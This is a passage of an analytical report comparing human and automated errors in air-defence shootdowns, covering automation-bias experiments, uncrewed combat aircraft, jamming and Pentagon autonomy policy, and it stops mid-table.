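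Kuwaiti forces were also under strain. The day before, an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at the port of Shuaiba in Kuwait, and Kuwait's defence ministry said its forces had engaged several hostile targets around dawn on the 2nd.

### The F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot ejected off the coast of Oman, and a drone boat picked him up. Central Command said the exact cause of the crash was under investigation (Bickerton, 2026, *US F-16 crashes near Iran*). President Trump said the jet might have been hit or might have had a fault (Cyprus Mail, 2026, *US F-16 pilot in good condition after fighter downed near Iran*).

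Some evidence points to friendly fire. Arab News' *Iran's military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash* reports that Iran's military headquarters said another American F-16 had shot the jet down by mistake, and that the Iranian news agency Mehr withdrew its earlier claim that an Iranian missile had hit it. Governments usually prefer to claim such a success, so Iran's denial is a little more credible, though Iran also gains from embarrassing the United States. According to The Yeshiva World's *FRIENDLY FIRE*, a second-hand source, officials familiar with the preliminary American inquiry gave Air & Space Forces Magazine a similar account, but Central Command had not confirmed it.

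However, an American official told CBS News that a surface-to-air missile had probably hit the aircraft, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti's *"Surface-to-air" missile likely shot down American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz*. Friendly fire is therefore a reported possibility, and the loss is not yet evidence about human decisions.

### Stress, expectation, bad data and broken coordination

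| Case | Stress | What the crew expected | Bad data | Broken coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stark* | Low until the attack | Iraqi jets would leave American ships alone | None known; operators missed the turn | Captain out of the room, warning sent late |
| *Vincennes* | Gun battle, under four minutes to decide | An Iranian air attack | Military IFF code from another aircraft, false reports of descent | *Sides* judged the track harmless but did not object |
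| PS752 | Fear of an American strike, under a minute | Cruise missiles | Radar misaligned by more than 100 degrees | No contact with the command centre |
| *Gettysburg* | Missile and drone attack | All friendly jets had landed | IFF and Link 16 faults | Plan not shared, no cease-fire for almost five minutes |
| Kuwait | Iranian attacks, deaths the day before | Iranian drones, by press accounts | Not published | Not published |

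Time pressure only partly explains these mistakes. The *Stark*'s crew had known about the Iraqi jet for many minutes and were calm, perhaps too calm. On the *Vincennes*, Rogers sensibly held fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but the reports he received in the extra minutes were wrong. More time helps only if someone uses it to get information that does not depend on the first mistake.

In every row, people's expectations affected how they interpreted the data they had. In 1987, the *Stark*'s crew saw little threat in an approaching aircraft that didn't answer radio calls. A year later, the crew of the *Vincennes* treated similar behaviour as a serious threat. The Navy had responded to the attack on the *Stark* by lowering the amount of evidence a captain needed before firing. Requiring less evidence reduces the risk of another *Stark* but raises the risk of hitting an airliner, unless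 crews also get better at distinguishing airliners from attacking aircraft.

It is hard to show that crews fire wrongly because of what they expect. Every crew in a war expects something, and investigators who know how a case ended can always find an expectation that fits. Carlson's crew on the *Sides* had the same intelligence warnings and held fire. To establish expectation as a cause, investigators would need to find that it is weaker in crews who decide correctly, but they rarely study those crews.

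An automated system might have done better than the crew of the *Vincennes*, because fear would not have affected it and a rule based on the recorded height and the civil air corridor would have had correct data for both. It would have had no such advantage in the other two cases, because it would have depended on the same faulty equipment. The Tor unit's software would have worked from the same rotated picture as its operator. On the *Gettysburg*, where IFF was broken, a system that treated silence as hostile could have fired on both jets, and perhaps on the third. A human operator could have the advantage of being able to telephone someone with a better picture, but the Tor operator tried to do this and could not.

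### Why these cases give no error rates

It would be useful to know whether people or machines more often fire on the wrong aircraft. To calculate a rate, one needs the number of wrongful shots, *F*, and the number of times someone or something correctly held fire on an aircraft that was no threat, *R*. The rate is then

*F* / (*F* + *R*)

Investigators count *F* carefully, because a wrongful shot leaves wreckage and usually leads to an inquiry. Hardly anyone counts *R*, because nobody writes a report when an operator suspects that an unknown track is an airliner and lets it go.

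The *Gettysburg* case shows how much the result depends on *R*. Suppose that a carrier in the Red Sea recovers 100 aircraft a day and that its escorts make one decision about each. The *Truman* had been there for about ten days, by Seck's account, so the rate of wrongful shootdowns would be 1 in 1,000. The Navy had been fighting in the region for about two years, and if carriers had operated at the same pace throughout, the rate over that period would be 1 in 73,000. Each rate is correct for the period it covers, and counting the near miss on the second jet would double both.

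Near misses and correct decisions also go unrecorded. The public knows about the second and third F/A-18s because the Navy was already investigating the loss of the first. If the first missile had also missed, the ship might have reported a technical problem and carried on. Carlson's correct judgement on the *Sides* is on record only because the *Vincennes* fired at the same aircraft.

Even a full count would not allow a fair comparison, because armed forces give people and machines different work. In an invented example, people are twice as accurate as the machine on every kind of track:

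| | Clear tracks | Wrong | Ambiguous tracks | Wrong | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 9,900 | 2 in 10,000 | 100 | 4 in 100 | 0.06% |
| People | 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 2 in 100 | 1.0% |

People appear to be about 17 times worse than the automatic mode only because they get most of the hard cases. If commanders switched on the automatic mode mainly in heavy raids, when tracks are hardest to sort out, the comparison could instead make the automatic mode look worse than it is.

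The cases are also hard to classify as either human or machine error. A person fired the missile at flight PS752, but relied on a radar picture that was wrong because people had set up the machine badly. Hodges decided to engage while relying on a faulty IFF system. It is not certain which launches a person approved in the 2003 Patriot shootdowns. Counting the *Gettysburg* as a human error and a Patriot incident as a machine error would hide the fact that they differ only in degree.

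Comparing people with machines properly also requires knowing how many real attackers each let through, since a crew that never fires will never shoot down an airliner. The *Stark* is the only failure to fire among these cases, and it is well known because so many sailors died. An operator who wrongly lets a reconnaissance aircraft pass may never find out.

Some of the missing figures probably exist. Aegis ships record the aircraft they track, which is how Fogarty's team could show that the airliner was climbing. A navy could search a random sample of those recordings and count the harmless aircraft on which a crew considered firing, though it would have to reconstruct what each operator had been thinking. Simulators avoid that problem because the organisers know what every track is and can give the same raid to people and to software. But a crew in a simulator knows that no one will die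 and may well expect an airliner to appear.

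## Do operators defer to the machine's identification?

People often accept a machine's wrong identification, but the rate varies widely between experiments. University students in a simulated cockpit followed 65 per cent of a computer's wrong instructions, while American officer cadets identifying aircraft gave in to wrong advice about 8 per cent of the time. Differences between the tasks probably explain more of this gap than differences between the people.

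### Bias, inattention and distrust

Automation bias is the unchecked acceptance of a machine's output. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on experiments conducted with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, divides it into two errors. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. An air defence crew would make this error if it fired on a friendly jet because software labelled it a missile. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, such as an attacker that set off no alarm.

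The type of error depends on the machine's output, not on whether the operator acts. An operator who lets a system in automatic mode fire on a mislabelled jet makes an error of commission, despite having done nothing. Researchers use the terms differently. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues use "automation bias" only for the effect of wrong advice and call the effect of missing advice "complacency".

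Attention can also lapse during a long watch with or without a machine's help, so a missed target alone does not show automation bias. Operators can make the opposite mistake and distrust the machine too much, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. An operator who dismisses a correct warning may let an attacker through.

Deferring to a machine is often sensible. Suppose an operator and a system each label a track friendly or hostile, the two labels are equally likely beforehand, and their errors are independent. If the operator is right with probability *a* and the system with probability *m*, then when they disagree the system is right with probability

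*m*(1 − *a*) / [*m*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *m*)]

With the operator's accuracy *a* at 80 per cent and the machine's accuracy *m* at 95, the machine is right in 83 per cent of disagreements. An operator who always deferred to it would do much better than one who never did, but would still be wrong in about one disagreement in six. Investigators of a shootdown see only a case where deferring was wrong, so they can easily call the operator biased. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) avoid this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* by defining the bias as relying on an aid more than its reliability justifies.

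### Students in a simulated cockpit

In the first experiment that Skitka reports, 80 undergraduates steered a symbol with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges. They had to respond to 100 events over eight trials of about eight minutes each. Half the students had a computer aid that told them when and how to respond. The aid failed to report six of the events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. These students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right.

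Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to report. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, so general inattention does not explain the difference. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges or map would have shown the mistake. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

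Students who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which appears to describe the same experiment, says in summary that the unaided students did better, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed.

The figures also suggest that the aid would have done more good than harm until it failed on about one event in five. It raised the share of correct responses by about 13 percentage points when it was right, but lowered it by 38 points when it was silent and by 65 when it was wrong. This rough estimate assumes that half the failures were of each kind and that the students behaved the same way whatever the failure rate. It also counts every error equally, which is reasonable for gauges in a simulator but not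 for a choice between missing a missile and killing an aircrew.

The students followed the aid even though they underrated it. On average they thought it was right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94. Patriot crews, too, may defer without the "absolute trust" that General Vane feared, and teaching them that a system makes mistakes may not be enough to make them check it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds, but they reported this feeling in a questionnaire afterwards, so it is unclear whether the feeling or the errors came first.

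In another experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and the pairs made about as many errors as the students working alone. Across both groups, they missed an average of 1.85 of six unreported events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve, however, and so was not free to watch for mistakes. Skitka writes that a parallel study of two-person pilot crews also found that the problem persisted. A Patriot crew's officer and assistant may therefore be a weaker safeguard than they appear, particularly if both are reading the same screen.

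Researchers had usually treated complacency and bias separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explains both through attention. It finds that people become complacent when they have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. The students with their joysticks were in that situation, and so is an officer who has to answer the radio while new tracks appear.

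Even so, Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that calling such errors "over-reliance" can mislead, because several mechanisms can produce them and more training will not correct them all. For instance, an operator may be dividing their attention reasonably. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a problem, and an aid reports 94 per cent of problems and never raises a false alarm. When the aid reports nothing, the chance of a problem falls to about 0.3 per cent. An operator with other work to do then has good reason to look elsewhere, and will occasionally miss a problem as a result.

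### Identifying aircraft with advice

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, studied an aid that answered either "friend" or "unknown". Much as with IFF, an "unknown" could still be a friend. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when the researchers had told them how reliable it was. The crew of the *Gettysburg* had no such information about their faulty IFF.

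Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant saw pictures of ten aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile, using details such as the shape of the wings and tail. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI system or a human analyst, whether it was fully tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was correct.

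Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time, but did not consistently favour the machine. They deferred most to the human among fully tested advisers, but more to the AI among advisers still in testing. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice. If so, officers may be no more likely to question an identification from another officer than one on a screen.

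These changes of mind are weak evidence of over-reliance. The 23 per cent includes people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants had also identified only 53 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance. By the formula above, someone who is guessing should follow any adviser who does better than chance.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They focused on the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong in those rounds, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of switching to its answer, compared with 18.2 per cent for the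 civilians. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, do not overlap.

The paper also gives lower figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, apparently because these are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that people resist good advice more than they accept bad advice. The number of trials casts doubt on this. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 cadet trials with AI advice, and the paper lists 516. Kahn and colleagues therefore seem to have counted every such trial, including those where the advice matched the cadet's initial answer. A cadet who started with the right answer and kept it would then count as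 rejecting correct advice.

Better evidence of distrust comes from *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, in which Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave people who were screening X-ray images simultaneous advice from a computer and from what they believed was another person. Participants often disregarded both, so this distrust was not specific to machines either. The crew of the *Vincennes* misread or misreported what Aegis had recorded. Kahn and colleagues cite the incident as a case of a crew rejecting a correct machine, which is a different failure.

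Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain why the cadets resisted wrong advice better than the civilians, but accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets also identified more of the practice aircraft correctly, 77 per cent against the civilians' 52. They still resisted wrong advice better after the researchers allowed for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. But the cadets all attended one American academy and took the test three years after the civilians, who came from nine countries. The cadets had also volunteered, for a little course credit.

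The cadet study confirms that future officers sometimes give up a right answer on a machine's advice. It did not test errors of omission, because the cadets never had to notice anything without help. They also gave their own answer before they saw the advice. In the cockpit experiment, the students got the aid's instruction first, while they were busy steering, and they deferred far more often. A battery crew usually sees the label as soon as it sees the track, which is closer to the students' position.

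### What makes people rely on a machine more?

The effect of workload is the best established, because the 2010 review found it across many studies. Time pressure probably works in the same direction, since a person who has no time to check the label must either accept it or ignore it. Horowitz and Kahn treat the effect of time pressure as settled by earlier research, but their own data do not isolate it, because their harder rounds combined shorter times with more heavily obscured aircraft. People changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in those rounds.

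People also rely more on an aid when it displays confidence or is described as reliable. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, asked 41 people to detect targets with an imperfect aid, and found them more willing to comply with it when it appeared expert and highly confident. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as fully tested as for one described as still in testing. Both advisers were wrong equally often in the experiment, so the extra reliance was misplaced, though it would have been reasonable if the description had been accurate. A confidence figure on an air defence display could mislead operators in the same way if engineers had calibrated it against the wrong mix of aircraft and missiles.

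Experience has a less certain effect. In the nine-country study, people with moderate knowledge of AI changed their answers about 25 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for those who knew least and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The differences are small, and in the cadet study knowledge of AI had no detectable effect on whether people followed wrong advice. Skill at the task seems to matter more. People who identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers in response to the AI 18 per cent of the time, against more than 25 per cent for those who identified none correctly. Studies of professionals such as pilots and radiologists have had mixed results on whether long experience protects them.

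Telling operators that they will be held accountable may do little to reduce their deference to the machine. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some airline pilots in a flight simulator that they would have to answer for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors. However, the researchers looked for this pattern only after the experiment, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing cues that had not been there, so what crews tell an inquiry after a shootdown may be unreliable.

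It is unclear whether people rely more or less on automation when the stakes are high. Pearson et al. (2016) describe an experiment by Lyons and Stokes in which people relied on it more when the risk was higher, but the experiment had only 40 participants, and the human adviser may have been inconsistent. Horowitz and Kahn cite research suggesting that people trust algorithms less as the stakes rise. This is a serious gap in the evidence about decisions to fire on crewed aircraft, and it is hard to fill ethically.

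### From the laboratory to the battery

| | Skitka's first experiment | Kahn and colleagues | Patriot crew in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Students | Officer cadets | Soldiers trained on the system |
| When the machine's answer appears | Before the person responds | After the person's own answer | With the track |
| Evidence to check it against | Gauges and a map, always right | The aircraft's visible features | Sometimes almost none |
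| How often the machine is wrong | 12 events in 100 | About half the time | Rarely per flight, perhaps often per alarm |
| Duration | About 67 minutes | About 12 minutes | Long watches over weeks |
| Cost of a mistake | None | None | Lives |

The students and cadets in these experiments had nothing at stake, so they may have been less careful than soldiers who could kill somebody. Soldiers are also better trained on their equipment. But the participants knew that the machine could be wrong, and they had reliable evidence with which to check it. A crew with neither advantage could well defer to the machine more than they did.

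The error rates of the students' aid and the Patriot system are hard to compare. Operators judge alarms rather than flights, so the relevant rate is the share of alarms that are wrong. About 6 per cent of the aid's instructions were wrong, while two of the eleven American Patriot engagements in 2003 were against friendly aircraft. By that measure the laboratory aid may have been more reliable, though the Patriot figure rests on very few cases.

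Crews who rarely see a machine fail may also check it less. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. If this applies to air defence, experiments with frequent machine errors understate how readily a crew would accept a rare error. The most relevant test is the first failure after a long run of correct advice, which Wickens and colleagues set out to study.

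This does not make a more accurate system more dangerous. The number of wrong outputs that people accept is

*N* × *q* × *s*

where *N* is the number of outputs, *q* the share that are wrong and *s* the share of wrong ones that people accept. Suppose engineers cut *q* from 6 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, a factor of 600. If the operators then stopped checking altogether, *s* would rise from the students' 65 per cent to 100, a factor of about one and a half. They would still accept roughly 390 times fewer wrong outputs than before. But every remaining error would get past them, so requiring their consent would no longer prevent any wrongful shots.

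## What changes when the shooter is uncrewed?

An operator who approves a shot from an uncrewed aircraft depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam. Unlike a fighter pilot, who can look out of the cockpit, the operator sees only what the link delivers. If the link fails, nobody is aboard to decide instead.

### How a remote operator authorises a shot

In a test over South Australia in December 2025, an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a jet drone designed to fly alongside crewed fighters, destroyed a target with an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. According to the drone's maker, Boeing (2025), an operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft took charge of it once it was airborne. A crewed F/A-18F flying in formation with the drone identified and tracked the target, and all three aircraft shared the data. The MQ-28 then moved into position, received authorisation from the E-7A and fired.

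A fighter's crew identified the target, an operator in a second aircraft approved the shot, and a third, uncrewed aircraft fired. The fighter's crew could check the target in a way that a drone flying alone could not. But the operator relied on a shared track, and an error in that track would have reached all three aircraft.

The consent message must also identify the operator's intended target. If it contains only a track number and the network reassigns that number, as it did with the *Vincennes*, the drone would have valid consent to fire on the wrong aircraft. A safer message would include the target's position and course, and the time, so that the drone's software could block the shot if these did not match the aircraft it was targeting. During a two-second delay, an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers only 500 metres, which matters little in itself but more when friendly and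 hostile aircraft are close together.

Even if the message is correct, the missile can hit the wrong aircraft. An AIM-120 flies most of the way towards the target's predicted position, which the launching aircraft can update by radio. It then switches on its own radar and homes in on what it finds. Suppose the flight takes a minute and the target, flying at 250 metres a second, turns back at the moment of launch. Without updates, the missile would head for a point about 30 kilometres from the real aircraft. It might find nothing there or lock on to another aircraft, as Hawley thinks a Patriot interceptor did with Nathan White's in 2003.

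The Department of Defense counts missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures to "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only targets an operator has selected. That condition is harder to meet for a drone that accompanies crewed fighters, because friendly pilots are always nearby.

### What uncrewed weapons have hit

Ukraine's sea drones have shot down crewed aircraft. The jet drones in the table have hit only target drones, or nothing at all.

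| Date | Shooter | Target | People on board | Who controlled the shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | Ukrainian Magura V5 sea drones | Two Mi-8 helicopters destroyed and a third damaged, by Ukraine's count | Yes | A remote operator |
| 2 May 2025 | Ukrainian Magura-7 sea drones | One Su-30 fighter, or two by Ukraine's count | Yes | Not established |
| Late November 2025 | Turkish Kızılelma | Jet-powered target drone | No | Not established |
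| 8 December 2025 | Australian MQ-28 | Jet-powered target drone | No | An operator aboard an E-7A |
| July 2026 | American YFQ-44A | Simulated target | No | A supervisor on the ground |
| November 2026 | American YFQ-42A | Simulated target | No | Not established |

The helicopters were patrolling near Cape Tarkhankut in Crimea when a Ukrainian special forces unit attacked them with R-73s, heat-seeking missiles designed for fighter jets. According to Kyiv Post (2025), the unit's commander called the attack a planned hunt for aircraft, and a drone operator targeted the first helicopter. Ukraine at first claimed to have destroyed one helicopter and damaged another. Ukrinform's *Magura drone boats destroy two Russian helicopters in Black Sea* reports that Ukraine later raised the count to two destroyed with their crews and a third damaged. Russia had by then announced the loss of two helicopters.

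The evidence that the second Su-30 was shot down is weaker. Kyrylo Budanov, then head of Ukraine's military intelligence, claimed in The War Zone's *Two Russian Su-30 Flankers Downed By AIM-9s Fired From Drone Boats* (2025) that Ukraine had shot down both fighters, but he had no video of the second, and the site could not verify his claim. Russian commentators acknowledged the loss of one. Its crew survived, and a civilian ship picked them up. Budanov said preliminary reports indicated that the second fighter's crew had died.

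It is also unclear how much aiming the boats' operators had to do. The War Zone assumed the missiles were AIM-9Ms, an older type that the boat would have to point at the aircraft. Budanov later said they were the newer AIM-9X, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Magura V7 Drones Used AIM-9X Missiles to Destroy Russian Su-30 Jet* (2025). The AIM-9X can lock on to a target well to one side.

These attacks show that a remote operator can shoot down a crewed aircraft. They are poor evidence that the operator can tell friend from foe, because the Ukrainians were hunting where they expected to find Russian aircraft.

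The hits on target drones had even less to do with identification, because the organisers supplied the targets. Baykar announced that its Kızılelma had hit a target with a Turkish missile about a week before the Australian test. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) so calls the MQ-28 only "one of the first" aircraft of its kind to hit an aerial target with a live weapon, and Boeing claims only to be first with the AIM-120.

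The American aircraft belong to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, under which the Air Force wants more than 150 uncrewed jets by 2030. In July the YFQ-44A, built by Anduril, fired an AIM-120 at a target that existed only in software. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the missile was inert. A supervisor on the ground gave the order to fire, while software found the target, worked out an intercept course and released the missile, according to New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026).

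General Atomics' YFQ-42A followed in November, firing from an internal weapons bay, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). Both aircraft were due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December, but the Air Force promised only "limited details" about it.

A test with a simulated target can show that the consent message arrives and that the missile leaves the aircraft safely, but not which of two real aircraft the missile's seeker would lock onto, or whether an operator would notice that one of them was friendly.

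### When the link fails

A drone that loses contact with its operator can fly home, circle until contact returns, continue against targets the operator has already selected, or choose new ones. Only the last option takes the choice of target away from a person. Attacking targets selected earlier still relies on human consent, which becomes less reliable with time. If a friendly jet is 40 kilometres from the selected target and the two fly towards each other, each at 250 metres per second, they meet after 80 seconds, and the drone's radar may then mistake one for the other.

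The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed or deteriorated, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version leaves out the sentence containing this requirement, and no later public version appears to restore it.

Dropping the 2012 rule on lost communications changed less than it seems. A weapon had to meet that rule to avoid senior review, but officials could still have approved one that didn't. Under the 2023 definitions, a drone that chooses new targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, and it needs the same kind of review unless an exemption applies. The department's general rule about breaking off an engagement or asking for more input also still applies. However, engineers no longer have a plain instruction about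 lost communications, and restoring it would be useful.

An exemption added in 2023 makes the loss more serious. It waives senior review for supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against "materiel targets". Unlike the exemption for bases and crewed ships, it does not require a time-critical or saturation attack. If a crewed fighter counts as materiel, a drone that automatically fires on an approaching fighter to protect itself may not need senior review.

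The definition of supervision should limit this. Operators must be able to stop a supervised weapon even if it fails, and the department's definition of "failure" includes jamming and degraded communications. A drone that kept choosing targets after jamming cut off its operator would therefore not seem to qualify as supervised. But the department has not said so explicitly, and an engineer might argue that a backup link is enough.

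The exemption is also hard to defend under the earlier rule for weighing lives. A drone that protects only itself saves no lives directly by firing, so any chance of killing a friendly crew is too high. The drone may be expensive, and losing it may leave others exposed later, but commanders can usually accept those consequences more readily than a pilot's death. The calculation changes if the drone is protecting a crewed fighter or a base, because firing could then save lives directly.

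### Will jamming lead forces to drop human consent?

The US Air Force says that its Collaborative Combat Aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon rests "exclusively with a human operator", who keeps command and control at all times (*Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, DVIDS, July 2026).

General Dale White, who manages the programme, describes it a little differently in the same statement, saying the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". He may mean only the steps after an operator has approved a particular target, which would match New Atlas' account of the July test. But the phrase could also cover a pilot who tells the drone to fire on anything hostile within a certain area, in which case a person would have authorised the use of force without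 choosing the target.

The Air Force's promise of control "at all times" is stricter than the directive, and the service could change its promise without changing the directive. No radio link can guarantee such control in a war. New Atlas writes that standard American combat protocol forbids autonomous release, but department-wide policy does not forbid it.

One argument is that jamming will push forces to stop requiring human consent for each shot. If a drone needs permission for every shot, an enemy can disarm it by blocking the message. If jamming blocks half the messages, the drones can take only half the shots their operators would have approved. Drones that fire without permission don't have this weakness, so each side has a reason to drop the requirement before the other does.

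A consent message is harder to jam than this suggests because it can be very short. For a given transmitter power and bandwidth, resistance to jamming is roughly inversely proportional to the data rate. If an operator's video needs a million bits a second and a consent message only 100, the message could withstand about 10,000 times as much jamming power. A jammer of fixed power would have to be about 100 times closer to block it.

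The operator needs information as well as a way to reply. A link that can carry a consent message but no video might show the operator only a symbol with a speed and height, much like the display in a Patriot battery. Jamming may therefore weaken consent well before it makes consent impossible, because the operator would still approve each shot but with less and less evidence to check the machine against.

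Putting the operator in a nearby crewed aircraft makes the control link harder to jam, because a signal is stronger over a short distance. But the pilot would then have to supervise a drone while flying and fighting, and people with several tasks tend to check automation less. Operators on a radar aircraft such as the E-7A have more time to spare, though the aircraft normally stays farther from the enemy.

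Jamming gives forces a reason to let drones continue attacking targets that a person has recently selected. The case for letting drones choose crewed targets themselves is much weaker, because a drone can retreat without risking a crew. Commanders will find it hardest to refuse drones that choice when the drones are protecting people whom a retreat would leave undefended. The passage of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine carried by NDTV cites speed and adversaries' progress in AI, rather than jamming, as reasons for full autonomy, so there may be pressure to stop requiring human consent even when the communications link works.

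### Telling a drone from a helicopter

Counter-drone weapons raise the opposite problem, because their intended target is uncrewed but a crewed aircraft may resemble it. They cannot use speed to rule out helicopters and light aircraft, as the hypothetical rule for a warship did. A Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia uses in large numbers, flies at about 50 metres a second. Many light aircraft cruise at about 60, and a helicopter can fly at either speed or hover like a small drone.

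Size distinguishes only some drones from crewed aircraft. A quadcopter is far smaller than any crewed aircraft, but an American Reaper has a wingspan of about 20 metres, nearly twice that of a small Cessna. Transponders help identify aircraft that carry them and have them switched on. A camera is often the best check, though darkness, cloud or distance can make it useless.

Slow targets usually leave time for that check. If a radar first detects a Shahed 10 kilometres away and the defenders must hit it before it comes within 1 kilometre, they have 180 seconds. The interceptor needs 15 of those, which leaves the operator 165. Lack of time is therefore a poor reason to fire automatically at a single drone. If 20 arrive together, the operator has about 8 seconds for each, and the case for automation is much stronger.

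Some weapons let the operator delay the final decision to hit the target. Janes reports a claim by the Ukrainian company Wild Hornets that an operator shot down a Shahed with the company's Sting interceptor, a small drone launched in this case from a sea drone. The pilot of such an interceptor steers by its camera, and so can look at the target at close range and turn away if there is someone in a cockpit.

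Drone raids have already led defenders to fire on crewed aircraft. On 25 December 2024 Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243 was approaching Grozny, in southern Russia, during a Ukrainian drone attack. It later crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin said that Russian missiles aimed at Ukrainian drones had exploded near the airliner. It is not publicly known whether a person or an automatic mode chose the target. The three F-15Es over Kuwait were also lost during a drone attack.

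Counter-drone equipment can endanger aircraft without firing. In March 2025 several airliners approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received false collision warnings. Senator Ted Cruz attributed them to counter-drone tests that the Navy and the Secret Service ran on a frequency close to the one the airliners' warning systems use.

Pentagon policy now puts more pressure on officials to approve counter-drone measures. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 5 November from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Under the memo, officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones.

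There is good reason for the memo, because unauthorised drones have repeatedly flown over American bases and approval has been slow. The memo also keeps legal reviews. But an official who refuses a request because a helicopter route crosses the area would apparently have to report the refusal as a risk, even if it prevented an accident. Vincent mentions no matching category for the risk of acting, but does refer to a separate agreement between federal agencies, reported on 9 November, to counter drones without compromising civilian safety.

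The reports could still be useful if officials also recorded why they refused and what the object turned out to be. The Pentagon could then count the harmless aircraft that people correctly chose not to fire on, the figure missing from the comparison between human and machine errors.

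## What gives an operator real control over an engagement?

An operator controls an engagement only if they can tell when the machine is wrong and still have time to act. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that air defence operators sometimes approve shots they cannot assess. Their study catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and examined the losses of Iran Air 655, MH17, PS752 and the two aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003. In their view, automation has given operators "minimal but impossibly complex roles". An operator has little to do until something goes wrong, and must then make sense of it within seconds.

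Bode and Watts set three conditions for real control. Operators must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation around them, and be able to question its selections instead of simply trusting them. They also need a way to abort the shot. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado met none of the three conditions, because the Army had taught them to trust the system and their battery had almost no outside information.

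Bode and Watts studied only failures, so their cases cannot show how often operators lack control. Some of the cases are also weak evidence that operators lacked it. On the *Vincennes*, Aegis had the airliner's altitude right, but the crew got it wrong. Bode and Watts attribute this error to the complexity of working with the machine, which is plausible, but almost any mistake at a console could be explained that way.

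Defenders of supervised air defence say it is a tested and accepted practice. Bode and Watts themselves report that at least 89 countries' armed forces use air defence systems. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) note that Patriot and Aegis are widely seen as successful. Even after the 2003 shootdowns, the Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence in that war "a substantial success".

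This record shows that governments accept supervised automation and that it can destroy missiles, but not that an operator could have recognised a friendly jet in time. Bode and Watts think this wide acceptance is part of the problem, because years of practice have lowered the standard for what counts as human control. Hawley has seen something similar in the US Army. He writes that nobody ever clearly defined its requirement for "positive human control", and that officials claim to meet it with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

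### Which safeguard addresses which failure?

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main weakness |
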